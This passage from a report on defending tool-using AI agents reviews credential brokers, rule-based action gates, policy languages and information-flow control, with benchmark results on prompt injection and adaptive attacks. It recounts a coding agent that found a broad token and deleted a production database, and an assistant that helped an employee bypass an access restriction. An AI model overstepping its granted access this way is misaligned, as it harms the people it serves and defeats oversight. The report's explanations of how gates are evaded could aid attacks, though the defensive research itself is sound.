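The gateway derives the certificate only from the user's message and ignores attachments, web pages and tool results. If a customer asks where her parcel is, instructions in a poisoned delivery note shouldn't make the refund tool available. The gateway gives much less protection against a dishonest customer, who can unlock the refund tool just by asking for a refund.

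The results depend on how well the certificate captures the request. With correct certificates supplied in advance, Zhu and Wang's measure of unsafe exposure fell from 100% to zero on synthetic tasks, which again largely follows from the design. In 306 end-to-end trials with real models, no unsafe action ran to completion. However, the gateway still accepted unsafe actions as drafts at rates of 9.1% to 27.3%, so the outcome would depend on whoever reviewed them. An additional processing step removed these drafts but substantially reduced the amount of useful work done.

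### Keys within the agent's reach

Filtering the tool list achieves little if the agent can find a key and contact the service directly. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a firm that makes car rental software. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports that the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential problem and tried to fix it. According to Railway, the company that hosted the database, the agent found a Railway token stored on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Railway later recovered the data.

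Nobody had tried to trick or persuade this agent. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single workspace or project. In heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says the firm had created the token only to manage web domains and had no warning that it could delete volumes. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway has since changed its API to hold deletions for 48 hours so that the owner can undo them, whatever the reason for the deletion.

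Long-lived access seems common. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms, in which 40% of the developers gave agents access that stayed live after the task ended. The survey comes from 1Password, which sells tools for managing credentials.

### Credential brokers

A credential broker is software that holds credentials outside the agent and uses them on its behalf. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company moved to this arrangement in its hosted agent service. At first, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to persuade the model to read its environment. An attacker who stole the credentials could then start new sessions without restrictions.

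Anthropic now keeps the tokens for outside tools in a vault. When Claude calls a tool, a proxy receives the call along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and contacts the service, so neither Claude nor the software that runs it receives the credential. *Securing Claude Managed Agents*, an outside review by the security firm Pluto Security, confirms that credentials in the vault stay out of the container, but notes that the container has unrestricted internet access by default.

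Other designs place the broker closer to the agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment where an audit found keys scattered through configuration files. A small proxy beside each agent now adds the key to outgoing requests and limits their rate, size and destination. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the proxy but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a local broker that lets the agent perform a narrowly defined action instead of giving it general use of a key. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for testing it.

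Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a broker made by their employer, Corvic. They ran code inside the agent's environment and looked for the credential in memory settings, files and outgoing requests. They also contacted services that send back whatever they receive, to see whether the broker attached the credential to the wrong destination. All 16 checks passed, and a call to GitHub worked without the code ever holding a key. A call to another service failed because the broker had put the key in the wrong part of the request. The error didn't expose anything, but it made the tool useless. With so few checks and no real attacker, the test shows that the basic mechanism works, but not how well it would withstand a determined attack.

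Kenney and colleagues also gave each of eight threats a score out of 25, before and after adding the broker. By their own judgement, the threat from a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the threat from a connection with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15. The PocketOS case helps explain the difference. If a broker had held the account-wide token and forwarded any request to Railway, the agent could still have deleted the database without seeing the token. A token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion.

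Anthropic prefers brokers to narrow tokens because relying on narrow tokens means assuming limits on what Claude can do with restricted access, and Claude keeps getting more capable. That is a good reason to keep even a narrow token out of the agent's reach. But a broker prevents theft and does little to prevent misuse, so a shop also needs narrow rights. Otherwise, a customer who persuades the refund agent can't obtain the payment key but can still get the agent to use it.

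### Access limited to the user being served

Rittenhouse and Johnson, in guidance reported by Help Net Security, recommend limiting an agent's access to what the person it is working for can access. If a customer can't open a record through the shop's website, the agent shouldn't be able to open it for her. The software applies her permissions when it fetches the data and removes anything she isn't allowed to see before the model sees it. This guards against Hardy's confused deputy problem, because the order tool searches only the logged-in customer's orders.

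Lee and Lee tested a similar restriction on individual fields in trade documents. The contents of protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when only the prompt told the agent to protect them, and in none when code applied the rule at the tool call. As with Uppala's filter, the zero largely reflects the design. In all 7 cases where protected information appeared outside the named fields, it still reached the model. For example, hiding a "home address" field would not hide an address typed into the free-text notes.

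An agent that works for an employee may need narrower permissions than the employee has. Michael Scott, head of information security at the data company Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026) that agents shouldn't inherit all of their users' access, because they may use it in ways that nobody foresaw. On this view, an agent should have a permission only if the user, the agent's role and the task all justify it.

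Ordinary access tokens can't express such a limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a token that permits sending email but doesn't specify the task or the recipient. Other software has to supply those details.

Narrow access also causes interruptions. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises developers to start an agent with a few low-risk rights and request more when it first needs them. It recommends requesting related rights together, which reduces interruptions but gives the agent some access before it needs it. People may also bypass a restriction that gets in their way. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case from the security firm NordLayer in which a company's official connection kept an AI assistant out of internal documents. An employee asked whether a separate access token would work, and the assistant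 confirmed that it did.

### Broad tools and delegation

Even a short tool list can leave an agent with dangerous powers, as Freysa's did. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a program are running. An agent can use it to add capacity or to shut the program down by setting the number to zero. Both calls use the same tool, so only a check on the arguments can distinguish them.

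Delegation can also restore access that a filter has removed. Suppose the shop's delivery agent has no refund tool but can ask a payments agent for help. If a customer persuades the delivery agent to pass on a refund request, and the proxy checks only the payments agent's role, the proxy allows the refund. Uppala says the filter doesn't defend against this.

Scott advises giving the next agent only the access it needs for the task and removing that access when the task ends. This is more workable than allowing an action only if every agent in the chain has the right to perform it. Under that stricter rule, the delivery agent could never obtain a refund through the payments agent, which would defeat the purpose of having a specialist. Even with Scott's approach, the payments agent would need to know which customer made the request and check her order itself, because the delivery agent's account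 may repeat her false claims.

There is little evidence on whether such schemes work. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, puts only two papers in its category for identity and delegation. One argues formally that if nobody can verify a single agent's identity or behaviour, this undermines the verification of every agent after it. Lee and Lee designed a limit on the rights an agent can pass on but did not evaluate it.

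### What the filter takes on trust

Uppala's guarantee assumes that whoever issues the identity tokens is trustworthy and that nobody has tampered with the tool registry. An attacker who stole the signing key could give an agent any role. The gateway itself can also have faults. In June 2026, GitLab's advisory database listed a critical authentication flaw in one tool gateway, with no fix yet available.

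The labels on the tools need the same care. Uppala's proxy shows a tool to an agent if the two share at least one attribute. If somebody labels a tool both "orders" and "payments" because it can look up an order and refund it, the delivery agent receives it. The filter has worked as designed, but the customer can now try to persuade the agent to issue a refund. Splitting the tool into one that looks up orders and one that refunds them would solve this.

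A tool can also change after the shop has approved it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends that the gateway store a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each tool's description at approval and reject the server if the description later changes. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* proposes that the agent's software accept only servers with a signed clearance, and only a fixed list of tools from each. The hash stays the same if the code behind a tool changes but its description doesn't, so the shop still has to trust whoever runs the server.

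## Rule-based gates that check each proposed action

A refund agent needs its refund tool, so the shop also has to check how the agent uses it. A rule-based gate checks the details of each proposed refund before any money moves.

### A $5,000 refund request

Bhattarai and Vu define the gate as a function, σ, which in simplified form is

σ(action, parameters, context) → allow or deny.

The action, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, comes from a fixed list. The parameters are the details of the request, such as the order number and the amount. The context is information the system gets independently of the model, such as who has logged in.

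Suppose the refund shop also sells in the United States, where refunds above $250 go to a member of staff. A customer who paid $80 for a toaster convinces the agent that she is the shop's finance chief and asks for a $5,000 refund to her card.

1. Propose: the model requests a refund of $5,000 on the toaster order.
2. Decide: the gate compares the request with the shop's rules and returns "deny".
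3. Execute: the code that contacts the payment provider runs only after an "allow", so no money moves. The model receives an error message and can explain the refusal or propose something else.

At the second step, the gate has these inputs:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Issue a refund | The model |
| Parameters | The toaster order, $5,000 | The model |
| Context: role | Customer | The login |
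| Context: order | Hers, $80 paid, delivered 12 days ago, nothing refunded so far | The shop's and the courier's records |

The gate allows a refund only if all of the following hold:

- The order belongs to the customer who has logged in.
- The courier delivered it within the last 30 days.
- The refund, plus any earlier refunds on the order, comes to no more than the price paid.
- The money goes back to the card used to pay.
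- The sum is no more than $250.

The request fails on the price and on the $250 limit. The customer's claim to be the finance chief isn't one of the rule check's inputs, so a more convincing story wouldn't change the answer. The real finance chief would get the same refusal if she asked through the customer chat. She would need a staff login and a rule that allows her role to make such payments.

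A small design mistake could undo this protection. If the refund tool had a field for the requester's role, and the gate read the role from that field, the model could fill it in with whatever the customer had claimed in the conversation. The gate's code would then apply its rules to that claim.

### The command-gate theorem

Bhattarai and Vu's theorem covers a correctly implemented gate, by which they mean one that is deterministic, checks every action and contains no language model. Under the theorem, no sequence of model outputs can make a system with such a gate execute an action that is missing from the list or one for which σ returns "deny".

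The paper gives no proof, but the theorem follows almost directly from its conditions. If every action has to pass through σ, and the system runs only what σ allows, a denied action can't run. The theorem is true, but it doesn't show that σ denies the right actions, since a gate that allowed every refund would also satisfy it. A shop therefore has to check whether its policy is right and whether the theorem's conditions hold in its own system.

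Complete mediation, in which a gate checks every action, is hard to achieve in practice. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built and tested FORGE, a gate that intercepts tool calls in several popular agent frameworks and requests made through two common web libraries. FORGE doesn't intercept network connections that an agent's code opens by other means.

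Bhattarai and Vu's theorem implicitly assumes that the facts the gate relies on are accurate, and Palumbo and colleagues make this condition explicit. If the courier's record has the wrong delivery date, even a perfect rule gives the wrong answer. When one step of a program starts several tasks at once, FORGE may also check an action before it has a full record of the events that led to it.

The ban on language models can fail less visibly, because a gate written in code may still depend on a model for its inputs. In *VeriGuard* (2025), the policy is code that has passed formal verification, a mathematical check that it does what its specification requires. In the experiments, a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the values the code checks. The verification doesn't cover that step, so a false statement that misleads the model could still change the decision. FORGE also lets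 a rule call a language model, for example to judge whether a message reveals private details. Palumbo and colleagues warn that such rules are inherently probabilistic, and leave open how often they fail under attack.

Bhattarai and Vu address the objection that nobody can design a good enough gate. They concede that deciding whether an arbitrary action is safe is related to problems that no program can solve in general. But they reply that a gate only has to enforce a policy that people have specified, and that the policy can be conservative. This is a good but limited answer, because whoever writes the policy still faces most of the difficulty.

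### Rules that a model writes for each task

Someone has to turn a policy written for people into conditions that a program can check. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) offers a small language for writing them. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only if the recipient is Alice. Progent applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error so that the agent tries another way.

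Writing such rules by hand for every possible request would take too long, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request. The model can then revise them as the agent learns more. For example, if a user asks the agent to do the tasks listed in an email, the first policy allows only a search for that email. If the agent then finds that the task is to summarize recent messages and post the summary on Slack, the model proposes a new policy that also allows the agent to read mail and post to Slack.

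This creates an obvious opening, since an attacker may have written part of what the agent reads. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one, using a solver, a program that can prove or refute logical statements. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the solver checks whether

A(P_new) ⊆ A(P_old).

If this holds, the new policy only removes permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval, either from a person or through a fixed setting. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval, so a person could plausibly review them. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink, regardless of what the model has read.

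Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another prompt injection benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to represent a careless user, so the solver's check couldn't keep out any permission that the model proposed. The low rates mostly show that GPT-4o wrote sensible policies against a fixed set of attacks. The first policy alone, which GPT-4o wrote before the agent had read anything untrusted, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

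*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that a hostile tool result might cause an update that relaxes those policies. The solver protects against such an update only if whoever approves policy expansions is willing to refuse some.

Progent also assumes that the user is honest, so on its own it is a poor fit for the refund shop. A model that writes the policy from the supposed finance chief's message may well allow a $5,000 refund. The shop would need to rely on what Shi and colleagues call generic policies, which people write by hand and which apply to every task. A policy written for a single task can't permit anything that a generic policy forbids.

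### Translating a policy that already exists

AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), lets developers write their own rules for an agent's actions and enforces them while the agent runs. Palumbo and colleagues credit it with an expressive rule language and deterministic enforcement. In their comparison, AgentSpec's rules, unlike FORGE's, can't trace how one event influenced another or follow an action across several agents.

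FORGE starts from an organisation's existing policy. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language first developed for querying databases. People can write the rules directly or have a language model translate them from prose. A "deny" always overrides an "allow", and if no rule applies, FORGE uses a default the organisation has chosen.

One of the airline rules, for example, denies a cancellation if the customer says she booked by mistake, unless the booking is in business class, is less than 24 hours old or is for a flight that the airline has cancelled. Insisting doesn't help her, but giving a false reason might, because the gate takes the reason from what she says.

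Palumbo and colleagues list three possible translation errors. The model may leave out a clause, add a rule that the text doesn't support or misstate a condition. Before anybody uses the rules, they recommend checking that every requirement in the text has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in the text. Software can also search the rules for contradictions and redundancies.

A rule can pass these checks and still be looser than the policy's author intended. The airline policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes a booking. FORGE's version accepts a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation and doesn't tie it to a particular booking. A customer who has agreed to change one booking could therefore satisfy the rule for a different booking that she never mentioned.

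It's unclear how common translation errors are. Palumbo and colleagues set out to measure compliance, task success and overhead, but not the rate of translation errors. The retail test by Yu and colleagues gives a rough indication. With their gate in place, 6.9% of the calls that changed a record still broke a clause of the written policy, so the code presumably didn't capture every clause in full.

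### Effects on ordinary work

A gate can make a customer-service agent more useful. Palumbo and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since superseded, on τ²-bench's 50 airline and 114 retail tasks. Each model attempted each task four times with FORGE and four times without it, always with the written policy in its prompt. The table gives averages over the three models.

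| Domain | Attempts that succeeded, no gate | With FORGE | Tasks that succeeded in all four attempts, no gate | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 74.7% | 81.5% | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Retail | 86.3% | 87.4% | 71.9% | 74.6% |

The benchmark counts a task as failed if the agent makes a change it shouldn't. When FORGE blocks such a change, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent often then finishes the task properly. The gains were largest in the 33 combinations of model and airline task where FORGE blocked at least one action. The share of these that succeeded in all four attempts rose by 45.5 percentage points.

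The effect varied by model. GPT-5.2 gained the most on airline tasks, where the share it passed in all four attempts rose from 34% to 62%, while Gemini's share fell from 76% to 68%. Gemini's drop could be due to chance, since there were only 50 tasks, or some rules may have blocked legitimate changes. The team also translated the policy for the same benchmark it used to measure the results, so a shop that writes rules for customers it hasn't met yet might see smaller gains.

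The drawbacks were much greater on AgentDojo, where GPT-4o handled many kinds of office tasks. In the following comparison, all the agents also received the user's request again after each batch of tool results.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model picks the permitted tools for each request | 3.1% | 73.4% |
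| FORGE, with rules on where an action's details came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The 0.9% overstates how often a forbidden action ran, because the benchmark counts some attempts that FORGE blocked as successful attacks. Without these, the rate was 0.2%, and the remaining successful attacks involved the text of the agent's final reply, which FORGE didn't check.

Bhattarai and Vu propose that a gate should reduce task success by less than 10%. FORGE met this standard easily in customer service but missed it by a wide margin on AgentDojo. The kind of work probably explains the difference. An airline has a written policy that settles most requests in advance, while an office assistant may have to act on instructions in a colleague's email, which can look much like an injection.

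The check takes little time. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond, compared with the 50 milliseconds that Bhattarai and Vu set as a target.

### Four gates against the same attacks

How strictly a gate checks an action's arguments makes a large difference. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four rule-based gates on 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five of the tools read information, and the other seven take actions such as sending email, deleting files or changing the settings of industrial equipment.

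In the first test, which involved no language model, Aljumaily and colleagues prepared 33 attack variants, each a tool call that would cause a forbidden effect, and counted how many each gate let through.

| Gate | What it checks | Variants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Whether the task may use this tool at all | 27 of 33 |
| Simple argument checks | Also the arguments, in a naive way | 18 of 33 |
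| Hardened argument checks | The arguments, allowing for different ways of writing the same thing | 6 of 33 |
| Task-bound permissions | Whether this task needs this exact action, and whether confidential data would leave | 1 of 33 |

All four gates are deterministic, contain no language model and check every call in the test. Bhattarai and Vu's theorem therefore applies equally to the gate that admits 27 variants and the one that admits 1. The difference between those two gates comes from the quality of σ, which the theorem does not cover.

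The strictest gate's result was near-perfect partly because its list of permitted actions is the same list used to score the attacks, as Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge. A real organisation has no such list to copy, so the three weaker gates are a better guide to what it might achieve by writing checks itself.

### The same gates with real models

Aljumaily and colleagues then tested the gates with two real models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, both very small by current standards. They ran 156 prompt injections against each model under each defence.

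| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B model | Attacks that succeeded, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Tool list | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 22% |
| Task-bound permissions | 1.3% (2 attacks) | 7.7% (12 attacks) |

The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of the attacks, and the strictest gate blocked nearly all of these actions. Every attack that got through was on the same task, which required the agent to write a status report. The injected text led the agent to write a false report, and the gate allowed it because writing the report was part of the task.

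If the 156 attacks were spread evenly over the 13 tasks, each task faced 12. The larger model would then have written the false report all 12 times, and the smaller one twice. The gate determined which attack could succeed, but how often it succeeded depended on the model. A more capable model isn't necessarily safer behind a gate, since the larger one here followed the injected instructions more reliably.

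The attacks came from a fixed set and didn't change when a gate refused them. This probably explains why the hardened checks did no better than the simple ones, because hardening helps against an attacker who rewrites a refused request in another form.

Static attacks also make defences that rely on a model look stronger than they are. When Aljumaily and colleagues marked untrusted text as data and had the 7B model screen it for injections, no attack succeeded, even without a gate. This outperformed the strictest gate, but 10% of attacks still succeeded against the 1.5B model with the same protection. Neither result shows how well the screening would work against an attacker who had studied it.

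The strictest gate didn't make the agents less useful. The 7B model completed 99% of its ordinary tasks with or without it. The 1.5B model completed 71% with the gate and 50% without it, because without a gate it took unauthorised actions in 40% of its ordinary tasks, even with no attacker involved.

The success rates may be somewhat too low, because the scoring counted a false report only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase, and because 13% of the smaller model's attack runs ended in output that nobody could classify.

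### Simulated persistence

Aljumaily and colleagues studied persistent attackers by replacing the language model with a formula for how likely it is to obey an injection. The gates were real code, but the model's behaviour was assumed. When they measured a real model separately, they found that the formula had the wrong shape. The simulated results are therefore more useful for comparing gates than for predicting how often attacks succeed.

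The simulated attacker had up to 25 attempts per task and tried different forms of the same request. It succeeded on about 85% of tasks against either the tool list or the simple argument checks, 31% against the hardened checks and 8% against the strictest gate. The simple checks were no better than having no checks once the attacker could vary the request, although they had looked much better against a single attempt.

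These percentages correspond to 11, 4 and 1 of the 13 tasks. Given enough attempts, the attacker succeeded on nearly every task where the gate had a gap and on none of the others, as expected with a fixed rule.

In a harsher simulation, the model obeyed every injection and tried the whole library of attacks. Some attack then succeeded in 23% of runs against the strictest gate, but none involved a tool that the study rates as severe, such as one that runs commands or changes equipment settings. (The study also simulates human approval, with an assumed error rate for the reviewer.)

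### Attackers who adapt to the gate

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that tests with static attacks have misled researchers before. Adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defences, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. Researchers had previously reported near-zero attack success for most of the twelve. Those defences relied on the model itself or on filters that try to recognise malicious text. Narisetty and colleagues wanted to know whether gates outside the model would work better.

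The test of Progent used Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the policy writer. The adaptive attack was designed to get the policy writer, the part of Progent that depends on a language model, to permit the attacker's action. The results below are averages over three runs on a small selection of AgentDojo tasks.

| Area of work | Attack success, no gate | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under standard attack, no gate | With Progent |
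|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

On average, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that designing the attack to persuade the policy writer made it less persuasive to the agent. If so, the low attack success rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong gate. They used a single handwritten attack and did not test attacks optimised by computer or attacks that use only permitted actions.

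The work has not been peer reviewed, and the team's employer, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle. Narisetty and colleagues say that Progent's developers also ran adaptive attacks, on GPT-4o, and found success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. The two sets of results are consistent, but neither team tested a current model.

None of these studies tests a rule-based gate on a frontier model against an adaptive attacker. Palumbo and colleagues used models close to the frontier, but their simulated customers weren't adaptive attackers. Kang and colleagues tested the CRAFT attacker against GPT-5.4, but their gates were language models. A suitable test may exist elsewhere, but in June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked a standard, independent way to test such gates against adaptive attackers.

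A stronger model can't make a correct gate allow what its rules deny, so showing that the $5,000 refund would fail doesn't require a frontier model. But it is still unknown how well a patient attacker using a strong model could find cases that a rule's author overlooked.

### What an incomplete policy costs

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated overlooked cases by randomly removing rules from the strictest gate. They assumed that the model obeys every injection, and scored the severity of the worst action in each run from 0 to 10.

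| Chance that each rule is present | Average harm |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 1.62 |
| 60% | 3.21 |
| 40% | 5.32 |
| 20% | 7.60 |
| 0% | 10.00 |

Harm more than doubled when a fifth of the rules were missing. The exact figures depend on the study's tasks and severity scale, but harm grew steadily as more rules went missing, and the remaining rules did not make up for the missing ones at any level of coverage.

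In this simulation, an attack succeeded because a rule was missing. A default-deny policy, such as Progent's, blocks legitimate work when a permission is missing. In Narisetty and colleagues' test on office tasks, Progent cut the share of tasks completed by about half, although no attack on those tasks succeeded even without a gate. A stronger model might have written better policies. The gate also required about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task, with nearly all of the extra work going into writing and updating rules.

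If a shop extends its returns period to 60 days at Christmas without updating the gate that checks refunds, the gate refuses refunds that the shop has promised. Customers complain, so the shop soon finds out. If the shop shortens the period and doesn't update the gate, its AI agent can pay refunds that are no longer due, and nobody has much reason to complain. Default-deny is therefore the safer choice for tools that move money, but only if someone reads the refusals and corrects the rules.

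## Rules on data flow and on sequences of actions

A gate that checks one tool call at a time can approve every step of a leak. Suppose the refund shop's buying manager uses an AI agent for office work. One of her files lists each supplier's prices, and only she, Ana and Ben may read it. A supplier emails to ask how its prices compare with the others', and the agent tries to help.

| Step | Decision on this call alone | Who may read the result |
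|---|---|---|
| Read the price file | Allow: the manager may read it | The manager, Ana and Ben |
| Summarise it | None: the model writes the summary without calling a tool | The same three people |
| Save the summary in an archive | Allow: the folder is hers | The same three people |
| Create a link to the archive | Allow: she may share her own files | The same three people, but the link works for anyone |
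| Email the link to the supplier | Allow: the supplier is a known contact, and the email contains no prices | The supplier isn't one of the three |

Scanning the email for prices wouldn't help, since it contains only a link. To refuse the last step, the gate needs a record that the link leads back to the price file. It could also refuse one step earlier, because a link that anyone can open gives access to more people than the file's rules allow.

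This can happen without an outsider asking for anything. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to copy a configuration file into a new project and later to publish the project. The file contains a secret key, so the two calls together make the key public. They observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku. They think a fixed policy for all situations can prevent this only through blanket restrictions, such as cutting off the network, which users would soon disable. A rule that tracks the key could be narrower, because the agent could still publish the project without the key.

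### Labels and how they spread

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go. A confidentiality label records who may read an item. An integrity label records whether the item came from a trusted source, or who might have written it. Data labelled untrusted is called tainted.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents in a system called FIDES, built at Microsoft. When the agent combines two items, x and y, the result gets the stricter label on both counts:

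readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

If the manager, Ana and Ben may read the price file, and the manager, Ben and Carl may read a contract, only the manager and Ben may read a memo based on both. If the memo also uses the supplier's email, the supplier counts as one of its possible writers.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input shaped its output, so the basic rule gives the output the combined labels of everything the model received. Once the model has read an untrusted email, everything it writes is labelled untrusted, including its tool calls.

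Before a call runs, ordinary code can check two rules:

- An action with consequences may run only if the request for it is trusted.
- Data may go out only if every recipient is a permitted reader. If R is the set of recipients and S the set of permitted readers, the check is R ⊆ S.

In the example, R contains the supplier but S contains only the manager, Ana and Ben, so the code blocks the email, provided that the link has inherited the archive's label. A better argument from the supplier or a reworded summary would not change either set. The output filter that Deep and colleagues tested could find only copied text, so it would miss a summary that shares no words with the original, but the label stays on such a summary.

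### How FIDES hides untrusted text

Applied strictly, these rules would leave an agent unable to do much after opening its first email. FIDES reduces the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack:

1. The email tool returns the messages, and code labels the text of each as untrusted.
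2. Since this text would taint the conversation, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. The summary goes into a second variable, also labelled untrusted.
4. The planning model requests a Slack message to the colleague, with the second variable as its text.
5. Code checks the request. The choice of tool and recipient came from the user, and the policy lets the message itself contain untrusted text. FIDES then inserts the summary and sends it.

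An instruction hidden in one of the emails can spoil the summary but can't change who receives it. A stricter policy could also require the message text to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send this summary.

Some tasks require the planner to know something about the emails' contents. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request, the quarantined model can give the planner a yes or no answer on whether an email contains one. A policy may accept this because a one-bit answer has almost no room for a hidden instruction, although it can still be false. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

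### Security and task completion in FIDES

The team tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and one fixed style of prompt injection. The table gives averages over five runs. The basic agent puts every tool result directly into the conversation. The last four columns show the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks, benchmark's count | Successful attacks, team's recount | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
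|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 160 | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 20 | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 23 | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 3 | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks explain the zeros, since the basic agent with checks also let no attacks through. Hiding the text without the checks still let 21 attacks through, because the planning model could open a tainted variable.

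The recount is reasonable, but it narrows the claim by excluding attempts that the gate blocked but the benchmark counted as successful, actions that the policy permits, and attacks that change a text without redirecting the agent. A company that relies on the altered text may still be harmed even if the agent stays within the policy.

Costa and colleagues also used the benchmark's attacks to choose the labels, marking a field as untrusted if at least one attack used it. A shop has no list of the attacks it will face, and an attacker could use any field that the shop wrongly trusts. The zeros therefore show that the mechanism enforces its labels, but provide little evidence of how well a company would assign them.

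The paper compares FIDES mainly with the basic agent under the same checks. With the four areas weighted equally, FIDES completes 50% of tasks and the basic agent 42%. An agent with no checks completes 84%, so for a firm that currently has none, adopting FIDES would lower task completion by about 34 percentage points on this benchmark. Palumbo and colleagues' rules on where an action's details came from lower it by about 21 points on AgentDojo with the same model, though the two teams set up their tests differently.

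These rules mostly hinder tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. Such tasks make up more than 40% of the banking and Slack tests but no more than 10% of the others. Many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file, and FIDES blocks most of the resulting actions by design.

Better models recover part of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%, because o1 handled the variables better. Its overall completion rate was 16 percentage points higher than that of the basic agent with checks. A current model might do better, but it can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

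### When the user is the one persuading

FIDES assumes that the user is trustworthy, which doesn't fit the refund shop. If the shop labels customers' messages as trusted, a customer can persuade the agent to request an improper refund. If it labels them as untrusted, the first rule blocks every refund. The shop therefore still needs a gate that compares each refund with its records. The confidentiality rule is more useful here, since it can stop the agent from sending one customer's address to another, whatever the customer tells the agent.

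Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested this kind of protection against outsiders who talk a personal assistant into disclosing its owner's data, without any prompt injection. An earlier defence, a prompt that made the model follow a strict consent procedure, had limited known attacks to 1.9% to 3.0% of the protected items. Three new attacks obtained 43.8% to 75.6%, mainly because the model didn't detect that it was being asked to disclose something, and so never started the procedure.

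The paper's own system, FlowSeal, labels records by source and uses code to check every call that writes or shares data. Across eight kinds of attack, it leaked between 0% and 3.3% of items. It scored 72.4% on ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. In a test with live Gmail and Notion services, leakage under one attack was 34.7% with another defence and zero with FlowSeal.

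FlowSeal combines rules with a language model, which makes the final comparison between the protected records and the proposed output. The model doesn't receive the conversation, so the outsider can't argue with it directly, but it can still make mistakes. The team also designed the three new attacks itself, and an attacker who studied FlowSeal might find better ones.

### Avoiding dangerous combinations

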